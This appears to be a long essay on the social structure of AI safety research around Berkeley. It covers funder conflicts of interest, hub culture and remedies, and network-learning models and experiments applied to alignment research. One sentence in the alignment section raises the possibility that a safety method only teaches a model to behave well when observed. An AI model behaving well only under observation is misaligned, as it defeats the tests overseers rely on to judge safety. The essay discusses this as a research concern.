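*AI Safety's Berkeley Bubble*, an essay signed "Mr. Counsel", argues that Berkeley cuts researchers off from classical liberals and from conservatives who care about the rule of law. Both groups have long opposed unaccountable power, so they might readily oppose an AI system that ends up above voters and courts. They also have influence over courts, regulators and legislators.

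The best evidence in Counsel is a public discussion from a few years ago about where to move a headquarters. In 160 comments, people considered walks, the cost of living and ticks, but almost nobody asked whom they would no longer meet. The final choice was between Berkeley and Bellingham, a smaller city that Counsel describes as much the same. Counsel suggests that somewhere near Boston should also have been on the list.

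The essay is presented as an outside view based on public discussion and a little experience. It is reasonable evidence of what people looked for in a city, but not of how a hub would treat a conservative applicant.

### Funders in the same building

When Open Philanthropy announced its 2023 grant for Constellation's office, it disclosed that some of its own staff worked there. Redwood's critics added that Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space, and that one of its co-chief executives sat on Redwood's board. They worried that these ties would prevent Open Philanthropy from judging Redwood impartially. They also thought the ties gave Redwood less reason to write up its research, because its main funder, unlike other donors, could find out about it in person.

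Steinhardt was disappointed that Open Philanthropy had not funded some academics he considered obvious choices, and saw this as a bias against universities. The employee who handled much of Open Philanthropy's technical safety funding said they had been slow to contact the people Steinhardt recommended, but had not rejected any of them. The employee attributed the delay partly to a flood of applications from people who had lost funding when FTX collapsed.

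If grantmakers are short of time and can assess people nearby more quickly, strangers will wait longer, even when the grantmakers do not favour their friends. This may be how proximity usually distorts funding.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals mainly with closer relationships. Employees who investigate grants must keep a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and others who might benefit, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends what to do. It may tell the grant's other approvers about the relationship, bring in an independent reviewer, or remove the employee from the investigation.

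The policy also discourages employees from joining the boards of organisations that receive or might receive grants, and suggests that they attend as observers or offer feedback instead. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* did not include this section. The rule may be new, or it may have already existed internally, since both documents are summaries. It addresses the kind of board seat that Redwood's critics objected to.

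The published rules do not mention sharing an office. An employee who accepts a $60 bottle of wine from a grantee has to disclose it, but might not think to disclose a year of lunches with that grantee. A catch-all clause covers any other interest that could cause a conflict, and adding "people I work beside" to the list would remove doubt about whether shared offices count.

Outsiders also cannot see how often anyone recuses themselves over a conflict of interest. According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the funder generally stopped publishing its staff's relationships with grantees in August 2017 and removed most earlier disclosures from its website. It did this to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It could protect their privacy and still publish how many grants each year involved a conflict and how many of those were sent to an independent reviewer.

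The main source of pressure is the funder's money, so moving its staff to another building would not remove it. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Researchers who depend on the funder have a reason to please it wherever its staff sit. Sharing a building may also help the funder choose better grants, because its staff can hear about failed experiments over lunch instead of only reading proposals.

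### The case for a close-knit group

Apparent conformity may just be people getting on with their jobs. In an online exchange, someone who knew both places compared Constellation with Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where researchers from several disciplines studied the long-term future. If someone brought a theory of how aliens might build advanced AI to Constellation, the writer said, people would chat about it for fifteen minutes over lunch and go back to work. At FHI, four people might spend three hours discussing it at a whiteboard, and one would offer to draft a paper. The writer also thought it was more acceptable at FHI to ask whether the risk from AI was real.

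A person who worked at Constellation replied that most people there have jobs to do, while FHI paid its researchers to study whatever they liked. They thought the culture probably differed too, but less. The first writer accepted that jobs mattered but thought they mostly worked by shaping the culture. At FHI, even people employed to do something else had often joined in.

Constellation's visiting fellows could help settle this, because they bring their own projects and have more control over their time than most employees. If they also drop unusual questions after fifteen minutes, jobs are probably not the whole explanation. The first writer did not want Constellation to change and valued its focus on urgent problems. A room set aside for open-ended discussion might provide some of what FHI had, though the writer doubted it would work without a strong identity of its own.

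Shared assumptions can also help people develop unusual ideas. Another writer thought that opinions about advanced AI were suspiciously similar across the field, and concluded that the field needed more close-knit groups. Few people can work out a whole new view of the future alone. Members of a group that agrees on some basic points can explore what follows without defending those points every time, and they feel less pressure to defer to outsiders.

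The writer's example was Epoch AI, whose researchers tend to expect advanced AI later than others in the field do. They are also more optimistic about making it safe and more worried about excessive regulation. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, became a visiting fellow at Constellation despite these views. But a group like Epoch can also develop blind spots. One reader complained that it had reacted to forecasts of early AI with distaste instead of curiosity. Someone on Epoch's team disputed this.

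Berkeley's groups also disagree with one another. People around MIRI and LessWrong mostly want to stop or pause the development of advanced AI, while people around Constellation and Redwood mostly look for practical safety methods and work with the companies developing it. When Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described the AI safety community as structurally inclined to seek power, Oliver Habryka objected to treating it as one group. He thought most of what effective altruists did about AI was harmful, and had tried to get their movement to shut down.

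Ngo compared the two camps to Episcopalians and Baptists, whose differences seem much larger to them than to outsiders. He suggested asking how fiercely the groups fight and how many policies they share. He said most of them all support interpretability research, warnings to policymakers and AI legislation. Another participant became less inclined to group Lightcone with the others.

The disagreement over whether to work with AI companies is real and important, so Berkeley as a whole is not an echo chamber. But both sides believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so their arguments do little to test that belief. They also tend to gather in different buildings, so a newcomer who has lunch in only one may hardly hear the other side.

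### Remedies and how to test them

Constellation has changed in several ways since the critique. It is independent of Redwood, although its interim chief executive used to work for Coefficient Giving. Outsiders no longer need to know someone to hear about its programmes. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 382*, for example, invited the blog's many readers to apply for a fellowship. Constellation says Rachel Weinberg, founder of The Curve, a conference for people who disagree about AI, now works on its events.

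Many of Constellation's events for outsiders, including the Senior Briefings Program, teach them what people in the field already think. The November 2025 industry workshop offered talks and question sessions with safety researchers, according to Constellation's *Network & Research*. Such events may be useful, but they test the field's assumptions only if visitors can argue back. Constellation already invites guest speakers to its weekly seminar, and could easily give some of those dates to people who think the hub's members are wrong.

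The table lists remedies that hubs and funders already use to some extent, and what would suggest that each one works.

| Remedy | Example | Complaint it addresses | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging users | Lighthaven, FAR.Labs | Deference to the operator | Organisations that criticise the hub keep their places |
| Outside visitors | Constellation's guest speakers | Shared assumptions | Members change their plans after a visit |
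| Mixed events | The Curve | Exclusion and shared assumptions | People from different camps stay in touch or work together |
| Published admission rules | Astra's four stages | Exclusion | Equally good applicants have equal chances, whoever they know |
| Several rival hubs | Constellation, FAR.Labs, Mox | Deference | People who leave one hub after a disagreement find a place in another |
| Separating funders and grantees | Coefficient Giving's independent reviewers | Funders' presence | Reviewers who do not know the applicants reach similar decisions |

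Charging users for space may make them franker, as Habryka suggested of Lighthaven, but it favours people who already have a grant. If the grant comes from the hub's own funder, they still depend on that funder. Having rival hubs has a similar weakness, because Constellation, LISA and FAR.Labs share a major funder, and a researcher who upset it could not escape the consequences by moving from one to another.

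Published rules help applicants know what to expect, but they do not show how the operator applies them. Suppose 12 per cent of Astra applicants with a referee from Constellation's network get in, against 6 per cent of those with the same test scores but no such referee. This could be favouritism, or the referees could know something useful that the tests miss. To find out, Constellation could compare the later work of people from each group who only just got in. If those without a network referee did clearly better, Constellation had been holding them to a higher standard.

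A similar check would work for grants. Independent reviewers could score a sample of old proposals with the names removed, including some from people who shared a building with the funder's staff. If those people's funded proposals scored lower than other funded proposals, proximity had probably helped them. The field is so small that reviewers would recognise some projects, and they should say when they do.

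Deference is harder to measure because people who hold back their disagreement leave no record of it. An anonymous form is a start, but a rise in complaints could mean either that the culture has become worse or that people have started to trust the form.

A seminar host could get better evidence with a private poll. Before the discussion, everyone would write down whether they believed the speaker's main claim, and someone would count how many people voiced doubts during it. If 12 of 40 people had doubts and only 3 voiced them, three-quarters of the doubters stayed silent. Some would have stayed silent anyway, since 12 people cannot all speak in a short discussion. The host should therefore compare how often doubters speak up among newcomers and senior members, and in sessions with and without a grantmaker. If doubters speak up less when a grantmaker is in the room, the hub has a good reason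 to hold some seminars without one.

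## When fewer connections help: models and group experiments

Members of a hub can reach wrong conclusions because they hide their doubts, as some visitors to Berkeley did, but they can also do so when they speak frankly. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) models honest researchers who learn from one another's experiments. In the model, researchers who see all of their colleagues' results are more likely to settle on the wrong answer than those who see only some.

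### How a group loses a good treatment

The researchers in the model choose between an old medical treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that could be slightly better or slightly worse. Each round has three steps:

1. Each researcher has a belief between 0 and 1, which is the probability she gives to the new treatment being better.
2. Researchers with a belief above 0.5 try the new treatment. The others use the old one, which teaches them nothing about the new one.
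3. Everyone updates her belief using her own results and those of her neighbours in the network.

The rounds continue until everyone is almost certain that the new treatment is better, or until nobody is trying it. In the second case, the group can never correct a mistake, because it will get no more evidence about the new treatment.

Researchers update by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. A belief of p corresponds to odds of p ÷ (1 − p), and a result changes the odds as follows:

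new odds = old odds × (chance of this result if the new treatment is better) ÷ (chance of it if the new treatment is worse).

Zollman's example has four researchers, A, B, C and D. Only C and D start with a belief above 0.5 that the new treatment is better, so only they try it. It is better, but both get a slightly disappointing result. Such a result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds.

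D starts with a belief of 0.66, or odds of 1.94. If all four researchers share their results, she counts both disappointments:

1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86,

which is a belief of 0.46. She gives up, and so does everyone else. The probability of this bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

If the researchers are instead arranged in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, each sees only their own results and those of their two neighbours. D's neighbours are A and B, who have no results for the new treatment. She therefore updates only on her own disappointing results, and her odds fall to 1.94 × 2/3 = 1.29.

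| Researcher | Belief at the start | After one round, fully connected | After one round, in the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D carries on, and her next results may win the others back. Three good results in a row would be enough to persuade B. Suppose a good result has a probability of 0.6 if the treatment is better and 0.4 if it is worse. The fully connected group then has a 25 per cent chance of having abandoned the better treatment by the end of the second round, compared with 7 per cent for the ring.

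The order of the ring matters, though. In two of the three ways to arrange four people in a ring, C and D are neighbours. Each then hears about the other's bad result, and the whole group gives up after one round, as the fully connected group does.

### A narrow range of hard problems

Zollman simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, running each network 10,000 times. Groups connected in a ring found the better treatment more often than fully connected groups, and a ring with one extra member in contact with everyone fell in between. He also tested every possible network of three to six researchers, and those with fewer links were generally more reliable but slower.

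In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman reported that the ranking of these networks stayed the same however much the treatments differed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeats the simulations with a much wider range of settings and finds that the ring's advantage often disappears.

In Zollman's model, the old treatment has a success rate of 50 per cent and the new one 50.1 per cent, and each researcher treats 1,000 patients a round. With so small a difference, the better treatment looks worse in about 46 per cent of rounds. If the new treatment's success rate is raised to 51 per cent, this happens in about a quarter of rounds, and the ring's advantage for ten researchers is under two percentage points. At 52.5 per cent, it happens in about one round in 20, and the ring has no advantage.

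Larger groups also have less to gain from a ring, because they collect more evidence. With 100 researchers and Zollman's tiny difference between treatments, the ring always succeeded and the fully connected group succeeded 99.12 per cent of the time. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

Rosenstock and colleagues never found the ring less accurate than the fully connected group in this model. They argue that fewer links help only when the treatments are nearly equal, the group is small and each round produces little evidence. Otherwise, having fewer links only slows the group down.

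Changing how the researchers behave can reverse the result. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, each researcher sometimes tries the option she thinks is worse. Rings do better than fully connected groups when she does this 5 per cent of the time, but worse when she does it 35 per cent of the time. At the higher rate, the researchers already explore enough, so they gain from seeing everything the others find.

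This suggests a better remedy than hiding results, which Rosenstock and colleagues find odd because it throws away evidence when evidence is scarce. A group could instead keep a few stubborn members on the less popular option, or agree in advance how much evidence it needs before dropping an option.

This can work well for the four researchers. Suppose they share everything and get the two bad results, but D has promised to run five more experiments whatever happens. There is an 81 per cent chance that the evidence will bring her belief back above 0.5 at some point during those five. If it does, she will have kept the treatment under study without anyone having to withhold results.

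Contact can also reduce how much evidence a group collects. In *Experimentation in Networks*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2022) model people who think ahead and experiment less themselves when they can learn from their neighbours' successes. In their model, total information falls as the network becomes denser, but people are best off with a middle level of contact, where discoveries still happen and spread.

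### Problems with many peaks

The researchers in Zollman's model have only two options, but many research problems have thousands of possible solutions, and improving one part of a solution can make another worse. Theorists picture such a problem as a rugged landscape in which height represents quality. Someone who accepts only small improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop there, even if another is much higher.

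In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated groups searching landscapes like this. Each simulated person copied a neighbour who was doing better, or tried a small change if no neighbour was. Fully connected groups improved faster at first because everyone soon copied the leader. Groups in which news travelled slowly did better in the long run because their members were still climbing different hills.

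A simple case shows why. Suppose that each of six people, working alone, has a 20 per cent chance of climbing the highest hill. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74 per cent.

If they all follow whoever leads early on, the group is really making one attempt, and its chance is much closer to 20 per cent.

### What happened with real people

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested this on people and got the opposite result. They ran 256 online experiments, each with a group of 16 people who searched a hidden map for the point with the highest score. The groups used eight different networks, and they did better in the ones that spread information quickly, even though the map had features that should have favoured the slower ones.

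Derex and Boyd (2016) offer an explanation in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. A player on Mason and Watts's map could jump from any point to any other, so a group that had settled on a low hill could find a higher one through a single lucky guess. Inventors can seldom make such jumps, because most inventions depend on earlier ones.

Derex and Boyd designed a game in which discoveries build on each other. They put 144 students into groups of six and asked them to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. Players combined three ingredients at a time, for 72 turns. The best combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines, and after the third step on each line, players could progress only by combining the two.

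In half the groups, each player saw what the other five had made. The other groups worked as three separate pairs for the first 36 turns. After that, players took turns visiting another pair, each staying for three turns before returning to their own.

| | Fully connected (12 groups) | Pairs with visits (12 groups) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on line A | 50% | 92% |
| Reached the third step on line B | 33% | 67% |
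| Reached both | 0% | 58% |

The fully connected groups had higher scores early on. But players usually copied a useful discovery within two turns, so the whole group soon followed one line. Switching to the other would have lowered their scores for a while. On average, these groups produced their best remedy after only 35 turns.

Seven groups reached both lines, and all seven were groups of pairs. If the arrangement made no difference, that would happen by chance about once in 440 experiments. This is strong evidence that the arrangement mattered in this game, but Derex and Boyd built the game so that nobody could progress without combining two lines. They also note that copying was easy and nothing was forgotten, while small, isolated groups in the real world can lose skills.

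Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, varied how often people were in contact rather than how many contacts they had. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map. Each person had 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds, and saw the others' latest routes every time, every third time or never.

| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average quality |
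|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | Good |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | Good |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | Worse |

Occasional contact kept the good average results of constant contact without reducing the chance of finding the best answer. The shortest route was found 48.3 per cent of the time with occasional contact and 44.1 per cent with none, a difference that could easily be luck. Even a group's leading player improved most when they saw the others' routes after a break. Those routes were worse overall, but they contained good stretches that the leader had missed.

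The benefit disappeared in a second set of trials, in which the computer saved each person's best route and let them reload it. People explored less, and all three kinds of group found the shortest route 38 or 39 per cent of the time. A break from colleagues seems to help only people who use it to try something different.

In another experiment, reported in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, participants in 16 data science competitions adopted other people's solutions only when these were better than their own. Groups with slower, less efficient networks won every time, on both their best solution and their average.

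How people copy each other may explain much of the disagreement. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* reproduces both Lazer and Friedman's result and Mason and Watts's in simulations. According to *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, well-connected groups do better when members adopt the most common solution around them, while groups with fewer connections do better when members copy whoever is doing best. Copying the most common solution delays agreement because several people have to adopt a new idea before it spreads.

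What people do together matters too. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, groups that first worked jointly on new solutions and then copied one another got both a high average score and a high best score. Fully connected groups did better than groups arranged in a line, as long as they had at least one round of joint work.

### Groupthink

In the 1970s, the psychologist Irving Janis proposed a different reason for bad group decisions. He studied failures such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and argued that close-knit groups can come to value agreement above looking realistically at the alternatives. Members keep quiet about their doubts, mistake one another's silence for consent and put pressure on anyone who objects. He thought the danger was greatest when the group was cut off from outsiders and its leader had already stated a preference.

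Later tests have given his theory mixed support. Historical case studies often find these symptoms before a disaster, but the symptoms are easy to find when one already knows the outcome. Laboratory experiments have not consistently shown that close-knit groups decide worse. The evidence that groups decide worse when leaders announce their opinion early is somewhat better.

The researchers in Zollman's model do not hide doubts or defer to a leader, so their mistakes are not groupthink and may need a different remedy. A private poll could reveal groupthink by showing that people disagree more than they admit. But if Zollman's fully connected group settled on the wrong answer, a poll would find no hidden disagreement, because everyone would sincerely believe it.

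### What counts as a link in a hub

A link in Zollman's model delivers every result immediately and in full, and the recipient trusts it as much as her own results. Having lunch in the same room creates a much weaker connection. Even a hub on one floor is far from fully connected, since start-ups in the co-working building that were more than about 20 metres apart didn't influence each other unless they shared a common area.

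Published papers also reach everyone, whichever building they work in. The additional information in a hub is mostly unpublished, and much of it consists of opinions about which research is promising. Opinions can do damage that the model leaves out, because listeners may count the same evidence more than once. Suppose that D hears about one disappointing experiment from three colleagues and takes it for three separate experiments. Her odds fall to

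1.94 × (2/3)³ = 0.58,

or a belief of 0.37. One experiment, counted once, would have left her at 0.56.

A hub's effect also depends on whether it creates new links or strengthens old ones. Many people in AI safety knew each other before they shared an office. For them, joining a hub mainly turns occasional contact into daily contact, so the route-finding experiment is a better guide than Zollman's model. For a newcomer who knows nobody, a hub creates links, and having no links is bad in nearly all of these studies.

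New links may also replace old ones, as seemed to happen at Jussieu, where neighbouring labs' reading became more similar. If a hub has the same effect, the field might keep the same number of links but have more of them inside tight clusters. In Zollman's six-person networks, clustering was associated with less reliable learning even after he controlled for the number of links.

### How hard alignment problems are

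Some AI safety questions are easy in the models' sense. For example, a team can often find out within weeks whether a new method for detecting when an AI system is lying beats a simpler one on a standard test. Researchers gain little from ignoring each other's work on such questions.

Other questions look more like Zollman's hard cases. Nobody can yet test directly whether a method that controls today's models will control far more capable ones, so each experiment provides only a little indirect evidence. Perhaps ten people in the field work on any one such question.

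In these models, a group is most likely to choose the worse option when the two are almost equally good, so the mistake does little harm. In Zollman's simulations, the worse treatment helps one fewer patient in 1,000. The harm could be much greater if two methods perform similarly in tests but very differently in use, which is a real possibility in alignment. A method that only teaches a model to behave well when observed could score as well as one that makes it safe.

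Two of Zollman's assumptions make his model overstate the harm from hubs. In the model, nobody outside the group tests the abandoned treatment, but universities and companies could keep studying a method that researchers in Berkeley have dropped. His researchers can also return to a reliable old treatment, and using it produces no evidence about the new one. Alignment has no such reliable method, and work on one approach often produces evidence about another.

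However, Zollman recommends well-connected groups when speed is very important, and many people in AI safety expect dangerous systems within a few years. For them, a less connected network that is slightly more reliable but takes many times as long to reach an answer would be useless.

### How many hubs and how often to meet

The experiment with the two lines of ingredients gives a rough way to think about the number of hubs. Suppose that there are two promising lines of research and that the people in each hub all settle on one of them, with equal chances. With h hubs, the probability that both lines have a hub working on them is

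1 − 2 × (1/2)ʰ.

The table applies this to 240 researchers whom the field could put in one building or divide equally among several.

| Hubs | Chance that both lines have a hub | Pairs of researchers who share a hub |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 28,680 |
| 2 | 50% | 14,280 |
| 3 | 75% | 9,480 |
| 4 | 88% | 7,080 |
| 6 | 97% | 4,680 |

With three hubs, there is a 25 per cent chance that all of them choose the same line, as happened in 3 of Derex and Boyd's 12 groups of pairs. The second and third hubs add the most variety, but every division leaves a researcher with fewer colleagues to meet at lunch. The table exaggerates both effects, since people in one hub can pursue different lines and most pairs of people in a large building never talk.

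The calculation also assumes that the hubs choose independently. Constellation, FAR.Labs and LISA share a funder, so they probably provide less variety than three independent hubs would. A fourth hub with the same funder and mentors might add desks but little new thinking. Even a small hub could add more if its funding or its members' backgrounds were different.

Separate hubs still need contact with each other, because groups that never meet cannot combine their discoveries. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) argue in *Divide and conquer* that a middle level of separation is best. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, likewise concludes that too many links reduce variety, while too few prevent people from combining what they know. Berkeley's rival camps may therefore be useful to each other if their members sometimes visit each other's offices.

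Visiting fellowships resemble the exchanges between pairs in the remedy game, because fellows bring their own work to a hub and take home what they learn. The game suggests that fellows should arrive with a line of research already under way. Someone who comes to Berkeley to find out what to work on is more likely to join whatever is popular there.

Within a hub, the route-finding experiment supports alternating between working separately and sharing ideas. Teams could spend two weeks developing their own plans and compare them in the third. The interval is a guess, since nobody knows how 50-second rounds translate into months of research. The time apart should be long enough for people to produce something different, and they should spend at least part of it on ideas other than their current favourite.

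Some contact should stay constant, because a fellow stuck on a bug needs help that day and a team about to repeat a failed experiment should hear about the failure immediately. Judgments about which approaches deserve more people or money are safer to delay. Before a meeting about research priorities, members could write down their own rankings and the evidence behind them, which would show when several people were relying on the same experiment.

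Funders can protect variety without keeping anyone apart. A two-year grant for a competent team working on an unpopular method has the same effect as D's promise of five more experiments, if the funder does not withdraw it after the first bad result.
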